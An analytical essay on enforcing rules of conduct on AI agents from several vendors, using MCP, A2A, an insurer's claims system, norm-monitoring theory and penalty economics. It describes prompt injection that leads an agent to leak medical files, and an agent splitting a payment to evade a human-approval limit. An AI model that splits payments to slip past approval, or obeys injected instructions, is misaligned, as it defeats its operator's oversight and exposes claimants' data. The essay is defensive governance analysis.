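# Enforcing rules of conduct on AI agents supplied by several vendors

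## Who supplies what, and whom the operator can command

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a task, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies that use agents often make only some of this themselves. They rent a model from one firm and a finished agent from another, download free software that connects the agent to databases and payment systems, and pass part of the work to agents that other firms run on their own machines. The operator is the company that assembles and runs such a system. Each organisation that supplies a part is a vendor, and each part is a component, whether a model, an agent, a tool server, an add-on skill or a remote service.

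The operator needs the whole system to follow its rules of conduct. These rules state what a component must, may or must not do while it works in the system, such as which data it may pass on or which payments a person has to approve. Companies have long enforced such rules on their own staff and software. When components come from several vendors, however, a company may be unable to look inside a component, tell its maker to change it, or make the maker pay when the component breaks a rule.

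### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and can hold an action until somebody approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. These parts can come from different suppliers. For example, an operator can run an open-source harness such as OpenClaw with a commercial laboratory's model. Because approval steps are often part of the harness, its supplier may decide whether the operator has one to switch on.

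Vendors now sell ready-made agents. Reid and colleagues cite Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents and OpenAI Presence as examples, along with bespoke customer-service agents whose makers often send engineers to integrate them with the buyer's systems. A company that buys agents this way doesn't need the technical staff to build them, but it still faces questions about its suppliers.

Systems that join several agents were not very common in mid-2026. Firms that spoke to Reid and colleagues had plenty of agents but had rarely connected them on purpose. Where a customer-facing system did chain them, one agent usually handed the case to the next and then stopped. This evidence comes from conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups (the acknowledgements thank ten people for them), so it gives an impression of the market rather than a measured rate.

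### Two protocols, and what a vendor declares through them

Parts from different makers work together because they share message formats. The two most important open protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server offers a list of tools, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and the agent's software calls them. When the project released its current version in July, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In this version, each request stands alone and must name the tool in a header, the outer label of the message. A gateway, which is software the operator controls and through which a component's messages and tool calls must pass, can therefore admit or refuse a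 call by the tool's name without opening the message.

The author of a tool server declares a description of each tool and the inputs it takes, and may add four yes-or-no annotations:

| Annotation | What the author declares | Value if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
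| Open-world | It deals with outside parties | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. All four annotations are also just hints. The protocol's maintainers note that a developer can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files (Model Context Protocol (2026)). During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, tell clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients trust a server because somebody installed it. If a guarantee has to hold, the maintainers advise enforcing it with access controls or in the software that runs the tool. According to the specification, MCP "cannot enforce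 these security principles at the protocol level".

A2A, by contrast, assumes that the agent at the other end is a closed box. Google published the protocol in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts it alongside MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the foundation's guide to the current version, explains that a client cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The client gets an Agent Card, a task number and the task's states, such as working, completed or waiting for authorisation. The card is a small file that the vendor publishes at a fixed web address. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference lists its core fields as a name, a description of what the agent does, the addresses and formats for reaching it, a version and a list of skills.

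A skill on a card is a name with some tags and examples. The protocol doesn't define what the name means, so two vendors can both advertise "fraud detection" and sell different things. Vendors can sign their cards cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but not that any of the card's claims are true. Ghumare notes that the client must still decide whether the organisation behind the key should get the work.

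Both protocols enforce rules about the form of messages. An A2A server, for instance, has to return an error if a client asks for notifications that the server's card does not list. But neither protocol penalizes a vendor for making a false declaration about what its component does with data. Any penalty has to come from a contract, a law or the loss of a customer.

### An insurer's claims system

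In this example, an insurer automates its claims with an orchestrating agent rented from vendor A, which supplies the model, harness and scaffold as one product. The orchestrator reads each claim, decides what needs doing and assigns the work. It sends doubtful claims over A2A to a fraud-checking agent from vendor B. Vendor B runs this agent on its own machines, using a model it rents from an AI laboratory. The orchestrator opens claim files and issues payment orders by calling an open-source tool server over MCP. Volunteers maintain the tool server, and the insurer runs its own copy. The insurer has placed a gateway on both the A2A and MCP connections. It buys from vendors A and B on their standard terms.

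Its two rules are that claimants' health data may go only to services on a list the insurer keeps, and that a person must approve any payment above $5,000.

| Component | Who has a contract with whom | Who can see inside | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent | Insurer with vendor A | Vendor A; the insurer sees its own settings and the traffic at the gateway | Vendor A; the insurer, by withdrawing its access |
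| Fraud-checking agent | Insurer with vendor B | Vendor B; the insurer sees the card, task states and results | Vendor B; the insurer can only stop sending it work |
| Laboratory's model | Vendor B with the laboratory | The laboratory; vendor B sees what goes in and comes out | The laboratory; vendor B can change supplier |
| Tool server | Nobody, beyond an open-source licence | Anyone who reads the code | The insurer, for its own copy |

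The laboratory is an upstream vendor, meaning a vendor's own supplier, and the insurer has no dealings with it. By contrast, the insurer can read all of the tool server's code and stop the server immediately, but if the volunteers publish a bad update, there is no company to bill for the damage.

A component is loosely bound when the operator cannot instruct, inspect or penalise its vendor beyond what the vendor's standard terms allow. All four components are loosely bound. This depends on the relationship between operator and vendor, so the same product from vendor A would be less loosely bound to a large bank that had negotiated the right to audit it.

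The payment rule is the easier of the two to enforce, because every payment order passes through the gateway. The tool's name is in the header, but the amount is among the inputs, so the gateway has to open the message to read it unless the tool's author has used an option in the Model Context Protocol specification that copies a chosen input into a header. If the insurer writes the rule to apply to each payment and not to each claim, an orchestrator that settles a $9,000 claim in two halves has complied with it. A gateway that checks each payment at the moment of payment applies the limit in force at that time. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a purchasing agent whose owner cuts its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation of several days. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

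The health-data rule is harder to enforce. The gateway can stop the orchestrator from sending a medical file to an unlisted address, but vendor B has to be on the list because its agent needs the file to do the check. That agent may then pass the file to the laboratory's model, a tool of its own or another subcontractor, and none of that traffic crosses the insurer's gateway. A2A has a command for cancelling a task, but vendor B's software carries it out, and the insurer sees only that the task's state has changed. The insurer also cannot recall the data on its own authority. Reid and colleagues treat this irreversibility as a separate risk wherever agents work across company boundaries.

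Some dangers come from a combination of capabilities and cannot be seen in any single component. The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, so an attacker who controls one document may get the agent to send the private data out. The insurer's orchestrator has all three capabilities, since it reads medical files, takes in documents that claimants upload and communicates with vendor B. The Model Context Protocol maintainers conclude that risk belongs to the session as a whole, so even an honest annotation on one tool cannot express it.

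### Three tiers of common authority

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first, singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's permissions and can act alone on the whole system. In the second, federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework, which consists of an agreement on obligations, liability and disputes, and common infrastructure such as message formats, identities and monitoring. They compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because both work within the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In the third, open environments, there is no common authority. Each party starts from distrust, and shared standards apply only to those who choose to adopt them.

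The insurer's system involves all three tiers. Vendor A's orchestrator belongs to the first, because Reid and colleagues count an agent that a vendor runs for a customer as one agent that the two deploy jointly.

Vendor B's agent is harder to place. Reid and colleagues put a business and the customers who have accepted its terms of use in the second tier, where the business sets the framework. On that reading, the insurer and vendor B share a framework, but vendor B, whose conduct is in question, wrote it. Standard terms need not provide any of the infrastructure that a fuller framework would bring, such as a shared log or joint testing. I would therefore be wary of the second-tier label, because in practice the arrangement is not far from the third tier.

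Some claimants will have an assistant agent fill in and upload their documents, and nobody vouches for those agents. Reid and colleagues list claims processing among their third-tier cases for this reason, and they warn that a company that assumes it is dealing with a human may place its own system in the wrong tier.

The tiers classify agents, so they do not directly cover the tool server, but the public directories from which operators pick such servers fall in the third tier. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that the share of MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a tool from an open directory secretly collects data, they write, there is no review board to remove it and nowhere to file a complaint.

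The tiers measure authority over a deployment, not leverage over a vendor. Vendor A's orchestrator is in the first tier, so the insurer can deny it permissions or turn it off. But the insurer cannot make vendor A retrain the model, and may never learn why the orchestrator acted as it did.

### Prevention, penalty and the company behind the agent

An operator can enforce a rule by prevention, which means making the forbidden action impossible or stopping it before it takes effect. Researchers on multi-agent systems call this regimentation. One example is the gateway that holds a $6,000 payment until a claims manager approves it. A penalty is a loss that somebody imposes after a breach: a fee reduction, suspension, removal from the system, or damages. Reid and colleagues instead pair prevention with recovery, which means detecting a failure and limiting the harm. Recovery can succeed completely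 even if the party at fault loses nothing.

Prevention needs a point of control that the action has to pass, and it works without anyone knowing who is to blame. Penalties require someone to notice the breach and then attribute the outcome to a component and the organisation behind it. They also require an identifier that stays with the agent or its vendor, since otherwise a suspended agent can come back under a new name. Suspension partly prevents and partly penalises, because it stops the agent from repeating the breach and costs the vendor revenue.

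Reid and colleagues hold that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient, and that an AI "is not sanctionable". Some identifiable party must therefore answer for each agent. Their argument is based on the nature of current agents and is untested, though the point about liability hardly needs a test because software has no money to pay damages.

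A rule for an agent is separate from a duty of the company that supplies it, even when the wording is nearly the same. "Do not send health data to an unlisted service" is a rule for the fraud-checking agent. "Vendor B shall not disclose customer data to third parties" is a duty of vendor B, which can sign a promise, insure against breaking it and pay if it does. Suppose vendor B's agent obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's document and sends the medical file to a stranger. The agent has broken the rule. Whether vendor B has broken its duty depends on the contract, and it may have a defence if it promised only reasonable care. Vendor B can also break a duty while its agent follows every rule the insurer wrote, for example by keeping the files for longer than it promised.

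To hold vendor B to its duty, the insurer would also have to show that the file leaked from vendor B and not from the insurer's own orchestrator. Each company keeps its own logs, and these can't be matched unless the companies have arranged it beforehand, for instance with signed records. If the file leaked from the laboratory, the insurer has no contract under which to complain to the laboratory and can only press vendor B to do so.

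## Formal theory of rules for independently built agents

Researchers on multi-agent systems took up the insurer's problem long before language models. In *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), Minsky and Ungureanu look for a way to hold software to one policy when its parts come from different organisations with little knowledge of each other. Much of this research concerns the form of a rule and who can check it, so it does not depend on how the agents work inside.

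### Writing a rule as a tuple

The literature calls a rule of conduct a norm and often writes it as a tuple, an ordered list with fixed slots. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, use four slots: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The survey of earlier models in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) has much the same parts. Neither list has a place for who owes the conduct to whom. An operator with several vendors needs to know that, so a fuller version has six slots:

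(who is bound, to whom, under what condition, to do or not do what, by when, with what consequence)

A rule takes effect when its condition is met. The bound party then fulfils an obligation by doing the required thing before the deadline, and breaks it if the deadline comes first. A prohibition lasts until the deadline, and the party breaks it by doing the forbidden thing before then. A program can check either type in one pass through a log, storing only whether the rule is in effect.

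Here are the insurer's two rules in this form, with a third that applies only after a breach. The deadlines and consequences are examples.

| Slot | Payment rule | Health-data rule | Leak-report rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Vendor A's orchestrator | Vendor A's orchestrator | Vendor B |
| To whom | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| Condition | It drafts a payment above $5,000 | It receives a claimant's health data | Health data has gone from vendor B to an unlisted service |
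| What | Must not issue the payment | Must not send the data to an unlisted service | Must report what went where |
| By when | Until a person approves | Until the insurer deletes the claim file | Within 24 hours |
| Consequence | Loses access to the payment tool | Loses access to medical files | Gets no more work |

The health-data rule was one sentence in the insurer's handbook, but it needs a separate tuple for each party that handles the file. A second tuple must bind vendor B's fraud-checking agent.

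Rules like the third one are known as contrary-to-duty obligations in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, where they caused considerable difficulty. The insurer's case fits a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, which has four statements: (1) vendor B ought not to leak; (2) it ought to be the case that if vendor B does not leak, it files no leak report; (3) if vendor B leaks, it ought to file a leak report; and (4) vendor B leaks. In the standard system, the first two statements yield a duty not to file a report, the last two yield a duty to file one, and the system does not allow both. The tuple avoids the contradiction because each duty applies only after an event activates it. A ban on filing reports would apply only while there was no leak, so it would no longer apply once vendor B had leaked.

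### Four designs for enforcement

The main designs differ in where the rule is kept and in how much they take for granted about the agents.

| Design | Who holds the rule | Who checks it | What it assumes about the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws | The designers, before the system starts | Nobody while it runs | Their programmers build the law in, or they gain nothing by deviating |
| Law-governed interaction | A trusted controller beside each agent | The controller, at every message | Only that they communicate through controllers |
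| Electronic institutions | The institution, as a script | The institution's software, at every message | They accept a role and use the institution's message formats |
| Social commitments | The parties, in a record of who owes what | Either party, or a body both accept | They recognise which messages create or end a promise |

A social law removes some of the actions open to the agents and leaves them free to choose among the rest. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed the idea for mobile robots, with designers who settle the law in advance. Tennenholtz (1998) studied stable social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, show that working out a law is NP-complete even for someone with a full model of the system, which means that no known method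 solves every large case quickly. The insurer doesn't have such a model, because it does not know everything that vendor B's agent can do. To design a stable law, it would also have to know what the agent or vendor B gains from each action.

Law-governed interaction requires far less knowledge. Minsky and Ungureanu treat agents only as sources and targets of messages, and an agent may even be a person. Each agent has a controller, and all controllers carry the same law. The controller keeps a record of its agent, called the control state, which the agent cannot alter directly. When the agent sends a message, the controller applies the law to the message and the control state, then forwards, changes or drops the message. It also attaches a hash of the law, a short value computed from its text, so that the receiving controller can reject messages sent under another law.

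Their worked example rations queries to a shared database. A regulator hands out budgets, each query uses one unit, and clients may pass units to each other. A controller drops any query from a client that has no units left. The same method would stop the orchestrator from splitting a $9,000 claim in half to get past the limit. The control state would hold an allowance of $5,000 for each claim, and every payment would reduce it. Each controller has only its own agent's record, so two agents could still pay half each if both had an allowance. The insurer could prevent this by issuing only one allowance for each claim and letting agents pass it on but not copy it.

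The law can also start a timer. In an extended version of the example, a client has to return its budget to the regulator if it makes no query for ten seconds. The controller cancels the timer if the client makes a query, and otherwise takes the budget when time runs out. The leak-report rule could work the same way, provided a controller learns of the leak.

Agents are not forced to use a controller, but they need one to reach a service that accepts only messages sent under the law. Minsky and Ungureanu concentrate on violations caused by bugs or ignorance. They add that protection against malicious agents requires certified controllers that sign their messages. The greater obstacle for the insurer is that vendor B would have to send its traffic with the laboratory through controllers that enforce the insurer's law, and a customer on standard terms cannot require this. Gateways in current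 products act as a controller on the insurer's side only.

Electronic institutions add a script for how agents interact. Josep Lluís Arcos and colleagues describe this design in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (2005), which *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) cites in its work on economic institutions for artificial agents. An agent enters in a role, such as buyer or auctioneer, and takes part in scenes, which fix who may send which message at what point. The institution's software passes on only the messages the scene allows. For instance, the insurer could open the payment scene only after the fraud check has finished. This design presupposes a shared framework, because somebody has to run the institution and every participant has to accept its script. Claimants' own assistant agents have not accepted any such script. Lee, Bu and colleagues, in *Toward a Science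 of AI Agent Societies* (2026), would not call such agents a society, because they have no common rules or way to settle disputes.

Munindar Singh's social commitments do not require a script. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. For example, vendor B commits to the insurer that it will return a fraud score if the insurer sends a claim file. Vendor B discharges the commitment by returning the score, and the insurer, as creditor, may release vendor B from it. Since messages create and end commitments, an outsider who has the messages can work out who owes what without looking inside either agent. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes work by Baldoni and colleagues that tracks commitments in this way to identify liabilities. But an agent can still break a commitment, and the creditor has to notice when it does.

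### Which breaches an observer can detect

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) works out exactly when an observer can detect a breach. It calls a complete course of events a run and defines a norm N as the set of runs that comply. A monitor m assigns to each run r a set m(r) of all the runs that might have happened, given what the monitor observes. The monitor reports a breach only if every run in m(r) violates the norm. If some comply and others don't, it cannot determine whether a breach occurred.

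Suppose that the monitor never rules out what really happened and sorts runs consistently into groups that look alike. It then catches every breach, without false alarms, exactly when the following holds for all runs r and r′:

if r′ ∈ m(r), then r ∈ N if and only if r′ ∈ N

In words, no two courses of events that look the same to the observer may differ in compliance.

The rule "do not send data to an unlisted service" passes this test when it binds the orchestrator. All of the orchestrator's outgoing messages pass through the gateway, which records their addresses. Two courses of events that leave the same record therefore involve the same addresses, so either both break the rule or neither does. The insurer's actual rule is harder to monitor because it covers only health data. If the gateway records only addresses, a message containing a diagnosis leaves the same record as one containing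 an office's opening hours sent to the same address. The insurer can either have the gateway read the messages or ban all messages to unlisted services, including harmless ones.

"Do not retain the data" fails the test when it binds vendor B. Vendor B's agent can return the same fraud score whether vendor B deletes the file or keeps a copy. The gateway records the same request, task states and result in both cases, so no analysis of its log can tell them apart. The copy of the health-data rule that binds vendor B fails for the same reason. So does the leak-report rule, since a vendor that conceals a leak looks the same in the log as a vendor that had none.

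Whether a rule passes also depends on which actions are possible. Suppose vendor B's agent ran on the insurer's own machine, with no outside connection and a disk that the insurer erased after each claim. Vendor B could not keep a copy, so the rule would pass with the same gateway log as before. Prevention can therefore make up for weak monitoring, though vendor B would have to agree to run its agent on the insurer's machine.

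Sometimes the insurer can combine monitors that are too weak on their own. Suppose every claim must end in either a payment or a refusal letter, but not both. One log records payments and another records letters. Neither log alone shows whether a claim was handled correctly, but together they distinguish all four outcomes. An alarm that reports only whether both things happened would not be enough, because it gives the same result for a properly paid claim and a forgotten one. Bulling and colleagues give an abstract example of this kind. They also prove that checking whether a set of monitors is good enough for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so the check can require a great deal of computation for large systems.

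Deadlines also matter for monitoring. If vendor B must delete the file "eventually", nobody can prove a breach from a log, because vendor B might still delete it tomorrow. With a 30-day deadline, vendor B has either complied or breached the rule once the 30 days have passed, although the insurer still can't tell which from the gateway.

Alechina and colleagues change the rule to one the monitor can enforce. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, but the camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. For slower cars, their monitor returns "undefined". The camera could enforce a limit of 70 perfectly, but this would miss everyone who drives between the two speeds. Their algorithm looks for the replacement rule that misses the fewest breaches of the original.

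They also mention a university that requires proper feedback on students' work. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. The insurer could similarly require a signed deletion certificate from vendor B within 30 days. It would know whether a certificate had arrived, but vendor B could send one and keep the file. If the file turned up later, the insurer could still use the false certificate as evidence in a dispute.

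*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) proposes a scheme in which agents monitor each other for rule breaches. Agents pay in tokens to use the system, and these fees fund the rewards for monitoring. The scheme does not rely on fines, because an agent that can leave and return under another identity may never pay them. In some versions of the model, no agent breaks a rule in equilibrium. In others, the designer can make the probability of a breach as small as desired. Simulations with 1,000 agents quickly settled into the predicted pattern. The scheme assumes that agents respond to the tokens and can see each other's breaches, so it would not reveal, for example, what data a vendor stores on its own disks.

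### Accountability as a process

When its own records can't settle a matter, the insurer has to ask vendor B what happened. Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as this kind of process. It begins when one party notices a bad outcome for which another seems responsible. The second party gives an account of what it did and defends it when the first party questions it. The first party then reaches a judgement and may choose a remedy.

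They take four types of remedy from research on public services:

- redress, which puts the error right
- sanctions on those responsible
- compensation for the harm
- changes that keep the failure from happening again

Sanctions and compensation are penalties. The other remedies can be appropriate even if nobody was at fault, as when a contractor followed every safety rule but the rules were inadequate.

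Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late because of an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight, and learns that a norm allowed this only if the map was at least a day old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, and has the drones fly more mapping missions and postpone their maintenance. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor. A rulebook that listed only breaches and sanctions would not have revealed the first problem, because the robot had followed its norm.

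The process needs records that someone decided in advance to keep. Cranefield and Oren want each agent to store the situation at every decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results, but they don't specify how much detail is enough. Under A2A, the insurer receives none of this from vendor B's agent. The insurer also needs a contractual right to demand answers. If a vendor answers questions but nobody can penalize it, the result is what Jonathan Fox, whose work they review, calls soft accountability. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and have not tested the process on working agents.

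### Contracts that software can apply

Two proposals from late 2026 write the terms between the parties in a form that software can check. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a client and a provider sign the same formal contract, and a program called an Airlock, which a third party can run, enforces it. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each call respects the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before executing the call. The contract's limits therefore hold even if the agent is malicious, and nobody has to prove anything about its reasoning. The Airlock can also hold a payment until the agent proves that it has finished the work. It then releases the money without asking the client again, so the client can't withhold what it owes.

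This guarantee is strong, but it covers only actions that pass through the Airlock and terms that the parties can write formally. The insurer's payment limit meets both requirements, but the rule against retaining data meets them only if vendor B also puts its storage behind the Airlock. And if the contract defines a finished fraud check as a completed form, vendor B's agent can prove that it finished the check even if it did the check poorly.

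Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are more concerned with legal responsibility for the agent. They point out that MCP and A2A can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their design, published in November, would enter AI systems and data in a registry and tie each entry to an identified legal person. Contracts would be cryptographically attached to the entries, and software would evaluate the contracts whenever an agent acts. A clause could incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. The same contract would govern what the agent may do and identify the legal person who bears the consequences, so a rule would bind both an agent and a company.

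Software can apply some clauses in this design mechanically but has to interpret others. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they leave a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks and empirical testing for later. The insurer's benefit would depend on both vendor B and the laboratory registering.

### When the rule is a sentence in a prompt

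Most of this theory is about agents with explicitly programmed goals and plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these agents with language models. A developer can add a rule to a classic system's knowledge base and trace how it is applied. A language model has no such knowledge base. A rule in the prompt is more text for the model to take into account during that session, and retraining the model is expensive. Natural language is also ambiguous, so an agent may take "any payment above $5,000" to refer to each instalment, or treat a manager's "looks fine to me" as approval.

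This weakens social laws the most. The insurer can't assume that anyone has built the law into the agent, and an agent that misreads the law may break it even when it has nothing to gain. Law-governed interaction is affected much less, since it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding. The monitoring condition still applies, because it concerns only what happened and what the observer recorded.

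*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests whether language-model agents understand that a promise can be released only by its creditor, the party to whom it was made. The test used an artificial workplace chat with scripted replies. Smaller models kept acting on promises after the creditor had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a released promise when a bystander told them to. Telling the models who may release a promise stopped them from deferring to people without that authority, but some errors disappeared only when the models also had the current status of each promise, which an agent could keep in its own ledger. The test doesn't measure how often these errors occur in real products, but it suggests that an operator should keep the record of commitments outside the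 conversation.

Some monitors also have to interpret language, for instance to determine whether a claimant's letter contains health data. Bulling and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms holds only if the monitor never rules out what really happened. A language model that wrongly classifies a letter as containing health data violates this condition, and may then report a vendor for a breach that never took place. The insurer can avoid this problem for the payment rule by recording the amount and the approval as fields in a form. For the health-data rule, the insurer needs to know how often the monitor is wrong before attaching a penalty to its result.

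## Economic theory of penalties for vendors

The penalty needed to deter a violation depends partly on how often the monitor is right. Suppose vendor B's contract with the insurer forbids it to keep claimants' medical files after each fraud check, but it could keep them and use them to improve its product. The files are worth $20,000 to vendor B. The insurer can use economic theory to work out what penalty would make a vendor that cares only about money delete the files.

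### When a penalty deters

Call the gain from the breach g and the penalty F. Let p1 be the chance that vendor B has to pay after a breach, and p0 the chance that it has to pay even though it complied, for instance because of a false alarm. A vendor that breaches can expect g − p1F on average, and a vendor that complies can expect −p0F. Complying is at least as good when −p0F ≥ g − p1F, which rearranges to

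(p1 − p0)F ≥ g

If p0 is zero, this is the classical account of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that rational actors comply when the expected penalty for breaking a rule exceeds the expected benefit. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because a vendor that may be penalised anyway gains less by complying.

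Now suppose that the contract caps vendor B's liability at $120,000, which is a year of fees at $10,000 a month. (OpenAI and Anthropic set their caps at twelve months of fees in their 2025 commercial terms, with exceptions, according to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*.) With g at $20,000, the cap sometimes leaves room for a sufficient penalty and sometimes doesn't:

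| Chance of penalty after a breach (p1) | Chance of penalty despite compliance (p0) | Penalty needed | Possible under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | $200,000 | No |
| 0.2 | 0 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | About $133,000 | No |

Since the insurer can't raise F above $120,000, it has to make the gap between p1 and p0 at least one sixth. Lowering the standard of proof doesn't necessarily widen the gap. If a lower standard leads the insurer to penalise 30% of breaches but also 15% of compliant vendors, the gap is 0.15 and the necessary penalty is again about $133,000.

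The gateway log can't show whether vendor B kept files. If the insurer based penalties on the log alone, vendor B would be equally likely to be penalized whether or not it kept them (p1 = p0), so no penalty, however large, would deter it. Any difference between p1 and p0 must come from other evidence, such as an audit, a former employee's account or a file found where it shouldn't be.

The same condition covers carelessness, where g is the money vendor B saves by skipping a precaution, p1 is its chance of paying if it skips the precaution, and p0 is its chance of paying if it takes the precaution. The condition also assumes that the vendor knows these chances and is indifferent to risk.

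A penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine for lateness. The parents treated the fine as a price for permission to be late. A vendor might treat a small fee reduction as the price of reporting a leak late, although the study examined parents, not companies.

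### Liability caps and limited assets

A vendor may also be unable to pay a penalty. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. Such parties take too little care and engage too readily in risky activities, since others bear part of the cost.

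A contractual cap has the same effect as limited assets. Suppose that a leak of medical files would do $400,000 of harm, and that vendor B can halve the chance of one from 10% to 5% by spending $8,000 on extra testing. The testing reduces expected harm by $20,000, so it is well worth the money. Whether vendor B does it depends on what it would have to pay:

| What vendor B pays after a leak | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Does it test? |
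|---|---|---|---|
| All of the harm | $40,000 | $28,000 | Yes |
| At most $120,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | No |
| At most $120,000, and only if it did not test | $12,000 | $8,000 | Yes |

The last row is a negligence rule, under which a party that took proper care owes nothing. Shavell finds that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, where a party pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, vendor B escapes liability entirely by testing, whereas under strict liability testing only makes liability less likely. But somebody has to establish afterwards whether vendor B tested its agent, and an operator on standard terms usually has no right to check. The rule also fails if the vendor has too little to lose. With only $50,000 at stake, vendor B would expect to pay $5,000 if it didn't test, which is less than the cost of testing.

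For the same reason, negotiating away the liability cap may achieve little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a result from Shavell and others that when a company's assets are worth less than the harm, its liability is effectively limited by the capital a claimant can reach rather than the sum a court awards. The paper also cites Che and Spier, who show that a company can arrange its finances to shield assets from claims.

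One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to parties connected with the one that caused the harm, such as its parent company. This reduces risk to the extent that those parties have their own assets at stake and can control the conduct of the party that caused the harm. Vendor B's parent company may meet both conditions. The laboratory that supplies vendor B's model probably has the assets, but it cannot make vendor B delete a file.

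### Two vendors and one result

So far the insurer has known which vendor to penalise. When several vendors contribute to one result, the insurer may see only that the result is poor. Economists call this hidden action in teams. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) presents a version from Holmström's original article in which nobody can observe another member's effort, only the team's total output.

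Suppose vendors A and B share equally in the value of correctly settled claims. Taking care costs each vendor 6 and adds 10 to their joint output, in thousands of dollars. If both take care, the output is 20 and each is left with 10 − 6 = 4. If B shirks while A takes care, the output is 10 and each receives 5. B keeps all 5, which is 1 more than it would have had by taking care, while A ends up with −1. A has the same incentive, so each vendor shirks whatever the other does, and both end up with nothing when they could have had 4 each.

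The trouble is that a vendor pays the whole cost of its care and receives half of the benefit. To give both vendors the full benefit, somebody would have to pay out 20 for every 10 of extra output, and the vendors cannot do this by dividing the output between themselves. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concludes that this creates a role for a principal, who runs an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget. The insurer can take this role by imposing a penalty on both vendors whenever output falls short of 20, and keeping the money. With a penalty of 2 each, the results are as follows (vendor A's first):

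| | Vendor B takes care | Vendor B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A takes care | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| Vendor A shirks | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

If vendor B takes care, vendor A now does better by taking care too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect. Care by both is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither vendor gains by changing its conduct alone. But shirking by both is also an equilibrium. If vendor B shirks, vendor A bears the penalty whatever it does, and would lose another 1 by taking care. The penalty alone therefore doesn't ensure care, and the vendors also need some reason to expect it from each other.

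The main objection to a joint penalty is that it punishes the innocent. A careful vendor whose partner shirks is certain to be penalized and loses 3. If bad luck made the output of two careful vendors fall short one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 1.11, and both would sometimes pay it despite their care. The insurer would also profit from every shortfall it declared, so the vendors would need a way to check its figures.

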